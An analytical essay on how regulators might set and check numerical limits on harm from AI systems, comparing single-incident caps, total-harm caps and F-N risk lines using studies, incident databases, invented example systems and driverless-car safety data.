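In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (April 2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues tested whether rules that group related incidents would detect real harm from AI. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. One criterion groups incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context within a set period, so that an assessor can judge their combined severity.

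Under the criteria, five cases were escalated, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded. The five were a state-sponsored hacking campaign, two Russian influence operations and two cases of harm spread over many people. In one of the last two, thousands of people acting independently used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other concerned psychological harm from chatbots, including roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with signs of serious mental distress. Gomez and colleagues say these two cases were escalated because of the joining criterion, since a single image or conversation would have been too minor to escalate. They also point out that SB 53's "single incident" wording doesn't provide for adding up related cases.

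But the study's own scores don't fully support this. The criteria require severity level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale, and neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm, even after joining. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the criteria contain no method for combining categories, so strictly neither case should have been escalated on severity. The study is small, and the same researchers wrote the criteria and judged the cases. It gives useful examples of what a narrow definition misses, but doesn't establish how often a broader one would work.

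The psychological case raised another problem because the harm continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition". If a regulator counts all of it as one incident, the incident never ends and the alarm never stops. They propose monitoring the rate of harm and reacting to unusual increases, as banks do with fraud losses.

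A rule based only on increases would miss system D if it killed a steady 100,000 people a year. The proposal also allows an alarm when harm in a given category passes a fixed level, which is in practice a limit on total harm and would detect D.

### Splitting harm and joining it

If each model version counts separately, a developer can turn 200 deaths over 13 weeks into 13 incidents by changing the version number every week. If each operator counts separately, the developer can divide the deaths among more incidents by licensing the model to 40 companies, much as the owner of a chemical plant could sell half the site. A developer might do either for ordinary business reasons, so a regulator couldn't easily prove that it meant to avoid the limit.

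A regulator also shouldn't discourage every kind of splitting. A new version number only changes how the regulator counts the harm, but releasing an update in one country first can reduce it. The developer may discover the fault after five deaths and save the other 195 people.

One way to tell incidents apart is to count all the deaths that a single repair would have prevented as one incident. Correcting the units for the heart drug would have prevented all 200 overdoses, whatever version or app the victims used, but not the drone crash. I think this test works better than the others for making developers find and fix faults. It works less well for protecting hospitals or other services from overload, because unrelated faults can fill the same hospital. For that purpose, a regulator should group all harm within a recovery window, even if the causes differ.

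The repair test can also become too broad. Suppose a model makes errors about 60 different drugs in a year, and each error kills one person. Correcting any one dose would have prevented only one death. But a regulator could argue that better testing of medical answers would have prevented all 60, which would make them one incident. Every fatal medical error would then count towards the same 50-death limit, turning the single-incident limit into a total-harm limit for medical advice.

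If the regulator treats the model's release as the cause, a single-incident limit covers all the harm the model does for as long as people use it. A model that kills ten people a year would exceed a single-incident limit of 50 deaths in its sixth year, but would never exceed a limit of 50 deaths a year. A single-incident limit this broad, with no time period, can therefore be stricter than a yearly limit on total harm.

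The form of the limit also affects how much the count matters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of receiving an update that kills 200 people. The British line for chemical plants, F = 0.01/N, would permit one accident of that size every 20,000 years, so the model exceeds the limit by a factor of 20. If the regulator counts each death as a separate incident, the model averages 0.2 incidents a year where the line permits 0.01, which is again a factor of 20. Dividing the deaths into equal groups makes no difference because the permitted frequency rises in proportion to the number of incidents.

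The Dutch line, F = 0.001/N², is much more sensitive to how incidents are counted. The model exceeds it by a factor of 40,000 if the deaths count as one incident, but by a factor of only 200 if they count as separate incidents. An operator therefore gains more from counting them separately under the Dutch line than under the British one. The incentive is strongest under an absolute limit of 50 deaths per incident, where the counting method alone can determine whether the model passes.

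## How well can the worst incident and the total harm be estimated?

Once a system is in use, a regulator can count its frequent small harms. The regulator has to use a model to estimate the risk of rare disasters, because it can't wait for several to happen before acting. A limit on total harm depends on both methods, since expected harm includes disasters that haven't happened yet.

### What an empty record can show

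A regulator can quickly estimate the total harm from system A by counting deaths, because its accidents kill about ten people a year, one at a time. If the regulator records ten separate deaths in the first year, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly average runs from 4.8 to 18.4, which is entirely below a cap of 20 expected deaths. After ten years and 100 deaths, the interval narrows to 8.1–12.2.

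Suppose the same system also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. This adds 100 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the everyday accidents. But the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. The regulator would almost certainly have ten years of good data consistent with about ten deaths a year, when the true expected number is 110.

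Showing that a chemical plant meets the British criterion, which permits an accident with at least 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, would take a much longer record. If a plant were exactly at that limit, the chance of *n* years without such an accident would be (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5% after about 15,000 years, so it would take a record that long with no such accident to show with 95% confidence that the plant meets the limit.

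Britain's 1,400 major hazard sites together accumulate 15,000 years of operation in under 11 years, although this combined record tests the average site, not each one. An AI developer can't add up the operating time of a model's copies in the same way, because a fault in the model is present in every copy. A million copies running for a year therefore aren't a million independent trials. The developer will also have replaced the model well before its record is long enough.

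Disasters are often too rare for engineers to estimate their probability directly, so engineers break each one into steps that they can test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large application of this method. For example, a disaster might require a pump, its backup and an alarm to fail together, when each fails once in 100 tests. If the failures are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a 1 in a million chance of disaster. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fire disables all three, the true figure is about a hundred times higher.

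Near misses provide more data than accidents alone. If operators catch 99 of every 100 dangerous failures, a log of those failures contains 99 near misses for each accident. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially, while practice in healthcare AI and content moderation is less standardised. Near-miss logs help estimate the risk only of disasters that begin in the same way as the near misses.

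### Why the largest event can dominate the total

Accidents vary in size, and in a heavy-tailed distribution, rare, very large ones account for much of the total harm. The usual model is a power law, in which the probability of an event larger than *x* is proportional to 1/xᵅ, where α is the tail exponent. Events ten times as large are a hundred times rarer if α is 2, but only about five times rarer if α is 0.7.

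At an exponent of 1, events ten times as large are ten times rarer. Accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths then add as much to the average as those with 10 to 100, and so does each further tenfold range. The average therefore grows without limit unless events have a maximum size. The same is true of the sum under an F-N limit line of slope -1. At a lower exponent, each range adds more than the one before it.

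The table shows the average deaths per accident if every accident kills at least one person and any accident that would kill more than the maximum kills exactly the maximum.

| Tail exponent | Maximum of 1,000 deaths | Maximum of 1 million | Maximum of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 14.8 | 21.7 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 208 | 1,668 |

Losses can't be infinite, because the world contains a limited amount of money and number of people. Chen and Wang (2024) accept this in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, but point out that models with an infinite average often fit the data better. Adding a maximum loss makes the average finite, but the average then depends on the maximum chosen. In the bottom row, it varies by a factor of about 70.

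Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in each incident. At that exponent, the sum of a large number of losses averages only about 3.3 times the largest one, however many losses there are. Longer records don't give a stable average either, because they have more chances to include a huge loss. Maillart and Sornette calculated that the total grows roughly as time to the power of 1/0.7, so ten years of incidents would typically contain about 27 times the losses of one year.

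This makes a total-harm limit hard to check by itself. For example, a model might have ten fatal accidents a year, with death tolls that have a tail exponent of 0.7, under a cap of 1,000 expected deaths a year. If no accident can kill more than 1,000 people, the model has about 240 expected deaths a year and passes. If accidents can kill up to a million, it has about 2,080 and fails. In the second case, an accident with more than 1,000 deaths would happen about once in 13 years, so the accident records in the two cases could look the same for a decade.

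The regulator therefore needs some bound on single events to know whether the total is acceptable. Something has to prevent accidents larger than this bound, such as a restriction on how many people can use an update before the developer has tested it. A law that only forbids larger accidents isn't enough. Neither is a cap on the probability of accidents with more than 50 deaths, because it doesn't limit how many people those accidents could kill.

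### Measured tails

The average number of deaths per terrorist attack seems to be finite. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) covers 13,274 fatal attacks between 1968 and 2008. For attacks with at least ten deaths, its results imply a tail exponent of 1.4, give or take 0.2, and the average is finite when the exponent is above 1. Even this small uncertainty greatly changes the estimated share of very large attacks. At an exponent of 1.2, about 1 in 940 attacks with at least ten deaths would kill 3,000 or more people, compared with about 1 in 9,200 at an exponent of 1.6.

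The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) found that two other distributions, whose tails eventually become thinner than a power law's, were also plausible. Data on ordinary attacks can't easily show which of the three curves describes the most extreme ones.

Cyber losses and pandemics have heavier tails. Chen and Wang cite studies that put the exponent at 0.6–0.7 for cyber losses and below 1 for pandemic deaths. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly followed distributions with an infinite mean, whatever the business sector. The average is therefore hardest to measure for some of the main dangers that SB 53 covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

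Missing data on small accidents can make a tail look heavier than it is. If the true exponent is 1.2, about 63 of every 1,000 accidents that kill at least ten people will kill at least 100. If reporters cover all 63 but only half of the smaller ones, a researcher will see 63 large accidents among about 530. The researcher would then estimate an exponent of about 0.93, which wrongly implies an infinite average. Cyber data could have the same problem if companies hide small breaches more easily than large ones.

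### AI incident databases

Estimating a tail exponent reliably requires a database that records how severe each incident was. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to weight self-driving incidents by severity, but the available field didn't classify even known fatal crashes as severe, including a 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot and a 2018 crash of an Uber test car.

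The databases also miss many incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six conditions for inclusion. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. If one kind of harm met each condition half the time, only 1 in 64 cases would appear.

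People are more likely to report sudden, dramatic harm to an identifiable person than harm spread over a population. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a single event for anyone to report. Databases can also record related events separately, so the number of entries may exceed the number of distinct failures.

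A change in the number of entries is equally hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity may lead journalists to ignore incidents they would once have covered. Public interest could therefore make a stable rate of harm appear to rise, and familiarity could hide a real increase.

Large companies also attract more coverage. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 incidents, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Both companies have a great many users, so their incident counts don't show that their models are more dangerous than others.

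To compare the safety of two systems, a regulator needs to know how much people use them. A car system with 20 crashes in 10 million miles is safer than one with five crashes in 1 million, other things being equal. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about the crash reports that US regulators require for automated driving. A regulator can apply a cap on actual total harm without knowing the mileage, because all 20 crashes count towards the total however far the cars drove. The regulator needs the mileage only to predict next year's total.

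The databases show that particular failures have happened outside a laboratory. After someone removes duplicates and checks the cases, the databases can also provide a minimum count. That count may be enough to prove that a system exceeded a yearly cap, but a low count can't prove that the system stayed below it.

### Attributing small harms to a model

Even system D's 100,000 deaths a year, about 0.2% of the world's deaths, could be hard to detect. If D drove cars, police reports would identify most of the victims. But if it gave slightly bad medical advice, its victims would die of heart disease and cancer like many other people, and the extra deaths would barely affect national statistics.

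A staged release could reveal such an effect. Suppose a developer gives an update to a random half of its 100 million users, who normally die at a rate of 0.8% a year. If the update raises that rate to 0.808%, about 404,000 people who received it will die within a year, compared with about 400,000 in the other half. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance. But the developer would have to link its accounts to death records, which few users would expect or welcome.

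Ziosi and colleagues found that companies disclose little data about who uses their models and how, and that standards for collecting this data are weak. Watermarks and other hidden patterns can sometimes show which model produced a text or an image, but not whether it caused anyone's death.

Cyberattacks leave more evidence, but much of it isn't public. Jackson and colleagues note that public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. The AI's developer may have logs of what an agent did and records of the model's training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that outsiders can't investigate causes or hold the developer accountable if it keeps such records private.

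Attributing harm to AI also requires an estimate of how much harm would have happened without it, and small errors in that baseline can produce large errors in the estimate of AI's effect. If there are a million attacks in a year, and the best estimate of how many would have happened without AI is 900,000, give or take 10%, AI could be responsible for as few as 10,000 or as many as 190,000.

For misuse, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends using past events to estimate what the risk would be without language models, then adding the effect of AI. This approach doesn't transfer directly to a model that escapes human control, because that danger never existed without AI. Past events will also become less useful for estimating misuse as criminals adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then have to recruit people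 and compare those who have AI with those who don't.

One such experiment gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI completed all three, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecasts had been 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet-only group. Only about nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

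Experts have also underestimated AI. In a survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a written troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The forecasters in the later study, by contrast, overestimated what AI would help novices do in a laboratory. A risk model needs judgements about both AI's test performance and its practical help to novices.

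### Quantitative models of AI risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success to get an expected yearly loss. The AI available in 2025 increased the estimated loss in seven of the nine models.

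Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for one of these models, which covers ransomware attacks against smaller companies. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. Where both humans and language models made estimates, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

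Errors compound when an estimate multiplies several numbers together. If each of four numbers is a third of its true value, their product is 1/81 of the true value. Treating the steps of an attack as independent can also make the estimate too low. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if an AI model that can do one step can do them all. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by asking how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did, but Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence.

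Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, describe validation as one of the least developed parts of the field, because the catastrophes being modelled haven't happened. Models also cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so many of their results may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but it can't show that the risk is below a limit. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, when there is too little data for a precise probability.

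One of the most detailed published estimates concerns epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers a future AI that enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps plan attacks. Righetti models how many people could carry out an attack, how many would try, how often an epidemic would follow and how many people it would kill. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records then gave their own estimates. The brackets contain 90% ranges.

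| | Baseline | With such an AI and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The top of Righetti's range for expected deaths a year with AI is about 250 times the bottom. A cap of 10,000 or 100,000 would fall inside that range, so the estimate couldn't show whether the AI complied. Righetti's estimates could still be useful for a limit that falls outside their range. For example, the British criterion permits an accident with 50 deaths at a yearly probability of up to 0.02%, and even the bottom of Righetti's range for the yearly probability of an epidemic with AI is more than seven times that.

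The 14,000 is also a median, so half of the simulated results were higher. A cap on expected deaths should use the mean of those results, which gives the worst cases their full weight. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the range implies a mean of nearly 60,000. A company and a regulator could therefore agree on the model and still report figures that differ by a factor of four, because one used the median and the other used the mean.

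Estimates vary even more for the largest possible event. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the median answer from 1,321 AI researchers was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. If such a catastrophe killed everyone alive, each percentage point of probability would add 80 million expected deaths. Any estimate of total harm that includes this risk therefore depends almost entirely on whose answer the regulator uses.

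Language models gave much more consistent answers, 90% of which were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This consistency isn't strong evidence that the answers are right, since the models learn from similar texts and tend to make the same mistakes.

### The incentive to estimate low

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives developers a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. If a developer lowers each of the four factors in a cyber model by 30%, each one may still look reasonable, but the estimated loss falls by 76%.

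Experience is unlikely to expose an error in the estimated chance of a disaster. If a developer puts the yearly chance at 1 in a million and the truth is 1 in 1,000, ten years without a disaster are only 1% more likely under the developer's figure than under the true one. A false estimate of everyday harm is riskier for a company, because a year of reliable data could contradict it.

To make manipulation harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. Separate assessors could each estimate one step of an attack, so that no single assessor could easily adjust an answer to reach a desired total. This works less well if the developer chooses the assessors. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which developers also paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. The remedies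 they list include pooled funding and assigning auditors from a regulator's rota.

Companies that invest more in finding misuse of their deployed products also report more of it, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes about the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Unless someone else did the counting, a cap based on those figures would penalise the developer that investigated complaints most carefully, which would discourage careful investigation.

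## How would different limits judge the same AI systems?

Even if a regulator knew exactly how dangerous every system was, which systems it approved would still depend heavily on the kind of limit it used. The four invented systems below illustrate this.

System P is a health assistant whose bad advice kills 40 people a year, one at a time. System Q is an agent that runs a power grid and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that kills 2,000. System R is a biology model with a 1 in a million chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 20 million. System S is driving software that causes 300 deaths a year in separate crashes and prevents 3,000 that human drivers would have caused.

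| Rule | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event above 50 deaths | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| At most 10 expected deaths a year | fails (40) | passes (2) | fails (20) | fails (300) |
| Both of these limits together | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| F-N limit line, F = 100/N | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| F-N limit line, F = 100/N² | passes | fails | fails | fails |

Both lines are lenient because millions of people might use each system. The British line for a single chemical plant, F = 0.01/N, is 10,000 times stricter than F = 100/N, and all four systems would fail it. Q would come closest to passing, but would still exceed the line by a factor of 200.

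### Which results look wrong?

The limit of 50 deaths per event bans Q, which has the fewest expected deaths of the four. It also allows P, and would still do so if P killed 40,000 people a year instead of 40. Both results occur because the limit applies only to the size of each event, regardless of how often it happens.

Under the cap of 10 expected deaths, S fails by the widest margin although it saves more lives than it takes, because the cap's baseline is a world with no road deaths. The cap also counts R as half as bad as P, which assumes that 20 million deaths in one epidemic are no worse than 20 million separate ones. Combining the two limits doesn't fix these problems, since a system must then satisfy the assumptions of both, and none of the four does.

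R passes the line F = 100/N for much the same reason. Each of these systems can have accidents of only one size, so the line is equivalent to a cap of 100 expected deaths. The two would differ only for a system with accidents of several sizes, where the line also produces the inconsistency that Høj describes.

With F = 100/N², Q's chance of causing a blackout would have to fall to 1 in 40,000. R's risk of causing an epidemic would have to fall to 1 in 4 trillion a year, or one epidemic in about 290 times the age of the universe. No developer could demonstrate a risk that low, so the line in effect bans any model that could conceivably kill 20 million people. The ban follows from the assumption that an accident's badness grows with the square of its death toll.

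Scoring the systems by expected disutility makes that assumption easier to adjust.

| Power applied to each event's deaths | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 40 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 300 |
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 300 |
| 1.2 | 40 | 9 | 577 | 300 |
| 2 | 40 | 4,000 | 400 million | 300 |

The scores of P and S don't change with the power, because each of their accidents kills one person. R becomes worse than P at a power of about 1.04 and worse than S at about 1.16. The lowest power in the table is Rheinberger's estimate from choices about road accidents, and 1.2 is the lowest power above 1 that analysts have proposed. Ranking R against P requires knowing the right power to within a few hundredths, and a regulator could hardly claim that precision. Q's position is steadier, since its score stays below P's until the power reaches about 1.4.

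A limit on harm within a recovery window could allow 200 deaths in any three months. P kills about 10 people in that time and S about 75, so both pass, while Q and R could exceed the limit. The limit of 50 deaths per event gives the same results. But if a version of Q caused five blackouts in a month, each killing 45 people, the total of 225 deaths would exceed the window limit even though each blackout stayed within the event limit. Repair crews might still be working on the first blackout when the fifth began.

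Few regulators could insist that the window limit is never exceeded. If they accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach each year, R would pass and Q would fail, although a country could recover from Q's blackout far sooner than from R's epidemic. This odd result occurs because every breach counts the same, however large it is.

### Do lives saved offset lives lost?

If the regulator subtracts the deaths that S prevents, S's total falls from 300 to minus 2,700, which meets any cap on expected deaths. But the comparison so far has been unfair to the other systems, because only S's description includes benefits. P might catch cancers early, and Q might prevent more blackouts than it causes.

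Driverless cars provide the best real data on such an offset. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities and regions. Waymo calculates that they had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 841 fewer crashes involving any injury, a reduction of 82%.

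The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large reduction in a broader class of crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

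Neither set of data shows how many deaths the cars prevent. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes, but it covered only about 50 million driverless miles. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have fewer than one death over that distance and only about three over 271 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. A system like S, with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, is plausible on this evidence, but nobody has yet measured such a reduction.

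An offset also requires deciding which deaths a system causes. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's figures and the human figures it compares them with both include crashes regardless of fault, which is reasonable for comparing rates. But a cap on the deaths S causes would be much harder to meet if it included everyone another driver pushed into S's path.

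The choice of human baseline also matters, because average drivers include drunk and exhausted ones. The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless cars on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires these cars to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). This standard is a comparison and sets no fixed number of permitted deaths. Suppose average drivers would kill 3,000 people on S's roads and competent ones would kill 1,000. S passes against either group, but a system that killed 1,500 would pass only against average drivers.

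Some people object to any offset, because the 300 people whom S kills are mostly not among the 3,000 who would otherwise have died. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, as quoted by the German patent office (DPMA), prohibited software from offsetting victims against one another in an unavoidable accident, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Software that swerves into one pedestrian to spare two has chosen a victim, whereas a regulator who approves S lowers the risk for road users in general without knowing whom the system will save or kill.

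That defence is weaker if the risk falls for some people and rises for others. Suppose 250 of S's 300 victims were cyclists, and human drivers would have killed only 100 cyclists. Total deaths would still fall by 2,700, but cyclists would face two and a half times their former risk so that others could be safer. A regulator could prevent this by requiring that no major group of road users becomes worse off. Waymo would apparently pass this test for injuries, since it reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

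Offsets are much more dangerous for R. If R helped researchers develop drugs that saved 5,000 people a year, its net expected deaths would be minus 4,980. Its chance of causing the epidemic could then rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 4,000 before its expected deaths equalled the lives saved. But the drugs would not help a society recover from 20 million deaths, so an offset that makes sense for a cap on total harm can defeat the purpose of a limit on single incidents.

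### Dividing a limit among developers

A country might decide that AI should cause no more than 100 expected deaths a year in total. A cap of 10 per system wouldn't guarantee this, because 50 systems with nine expected deaths each would add up to 450. Nuclear rules have the same gap. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American regulators require operators to keep the chance of a damaged reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. With roughly 95 reactors at that limit, the country would have a damaged core about once a century, and with 950 it would have one about every ten years.

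The simplest solution is to divide the 100 deaths equally, so that each of ten developers gets 10. P and R would then fail if each system had a different developer, even though the three systems together have only 62 expected deaths and Q's developer uses a fifth of its share. An equal division also rewards a developer for splitting into two companies. If the regulator instead based each system's share on its number of users, the share per user would have to shrink as AI use grew, or the total would exceed 100.

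Developers could trade their shares, as power companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. P's developer could then buy the eight deaths that Q's developer doesn't need, and the total would stay fixed. Many people would find it repugnant to trade permission to kill. R's developer could also buy too few permits. It would need permits for 20 expected deaths, but would buy permits for only two if it estimated the risk at a tenth of the true figure. A regulator can check P's purchases against the number of people P kills, but has no comparable way to check R's.

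Dividing responsibility is even harder when one system's effect depends on another. Suppose a rival releases a model that could help the same terrorists as much as R could. Withdrawing only one of the two models would prevent no deaths, because the terrorists would use the other. Under a limit that counts only the risk each model adds to what already exists, both would score zero and pass, even though withdrawing both would prevent 20 expected deaths a year.

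Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the baseline for such a limit should include competitors' current systems, or even their expected future ones. If it did, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint effect in game theory, averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could arrive. If the terrorists need only one of the two models, whichever arrives first adds 20 expected deaths and the other adds none, so each model's share is 10. The shares are also 10 each if the terrorists need both models, one to design a virus and the other to guide the laboratory work. In that case, withdrawing either model would prevent all 20 deaths, so adding up their separate effects would give 40. Under the Shapley value, both models would just meet a cap of 10 expected deaths per model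 while together adding 20, so even a fair division needs an overall limit.

Single-incident limits can fail in the same way when several companies build on one model, as with the faulty drug doses, unless the regulator applies the limit to the shared model. The regulator can also divide an allowed probability of disaster among developers. If it allows each of ten developers a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, the yearly chance that at least one does so is at most 1 in 10,000, whether or not their systems fail independently. But systems with the same flaw may fail together, and limiting the chance of each failure doesn't limit how large a joint failure could be.

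### What happens when a system reaches its limit?

If the regulator withdrew S as soon as it reached its limit, more people would die. Suppose the limit is 150 deaths a year. S reaches it around the end of June, and human drivers take over. They kill 1,500 people in the rest of the year, where S would have killed 150, so the withdrawal causes 1,350 extra deaths.

Chance would also trigger many withdrawals. A system that averages eight deaths a year, each in a separate incident, has more than ten in about 18% of years, so a yearly cap of ten actual deaths would regularly remove systems that comply on average. A worse system that averages 12 would stay within the cap in about 35% of years. For frequent small harms, it is better for a breach to trigger an investigation than an automatic ban, unless the excess is too large for chance to explain.

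R needs the opposite approach, since its limit is meant to prevent even a first accident. A regulator would have to act when the estimated risk rose, for example after tests showed that R could guide a novice through a step it had previously got wrong. The developer could still restrict access then if it ran R on its own computers, but if it had published the model's weights, nobody could recall the copies. Switching off Q, an agent that runs a power grid, might itself cause a blackout, so its operator should have to have a tested backup in place before the regulator sets any limit that could require a shutdown.

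Koessler and colleagues describe several responses between doing nothing and a ban. A company that crosses a threshold might have to notify its board or the regulator, and either could have a veto. Or it might have to run more thorough tests with outside evaluators. A regulator can also combine two thresholds, as Britain does with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Behrens and Özcan note that in nuclear power, the regulator can withdraw an operator's licence.

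American road safety regulators look for defects, so they can act well before total harm nears a cap. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. On November 6, 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, also reports that the inquiry questions the recall's effectiveness. Waymo's recall filing said there had been no collisions. A limit on deaths alone would have given the regulator no reason to investigate, and a generous offset for lives saved might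 have given the company an excuse to avoid looking into the problem.

The public has sometimes imposed a much harsher limit than any regulator. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a driverless Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the companies' programmes. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of an isolated incident. That is good advice for S but would be bad advice for R, because a single incident involving R could reveal almost everything that matters.

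### The case for cost-benefit analysis

Economists often object to fixed limits because such limits ignore what safety costs. Suppose society values preventing a death at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use. For $60 million a year, P's developer could add an automatic check that prevents 25 of P's 40 deaths. For another $200 million, it could also have doctors review risky answers, which would prevent 10 more. The automatic check is worth $250 million, so it is clearly a good purchase, but the doctors' review is worth only $100 million, half of what it costs.

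A cap of 10 expected deaths is too strict for P, which still has 15 with the automatic check alone. The developer would have to pay for the doctors as well, and the same $200 million could save 20 people if a health service spent it on treatments that cost $10 million per life. The cap is too lax for Q, which is already under it with two expected deaths. Q's operator has no reason to install a $15 million backup that would remove the risk, even though the backup would be worth $20 million.

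The numbers regulators choose can also look arbitrary. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the accepted yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Differences in benefits can hardly explain this 100,000-fold range.

Delay also causes harm. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which compared releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones. The study found that early release prevented more harm. A regulator who kept S off the road for ten years until it could meet a cap of 10 deaths would give up a net 27,000 lives saved. This result counts against a cap that ignores benefits, but much less against a limit on large accidents, which S already meets.

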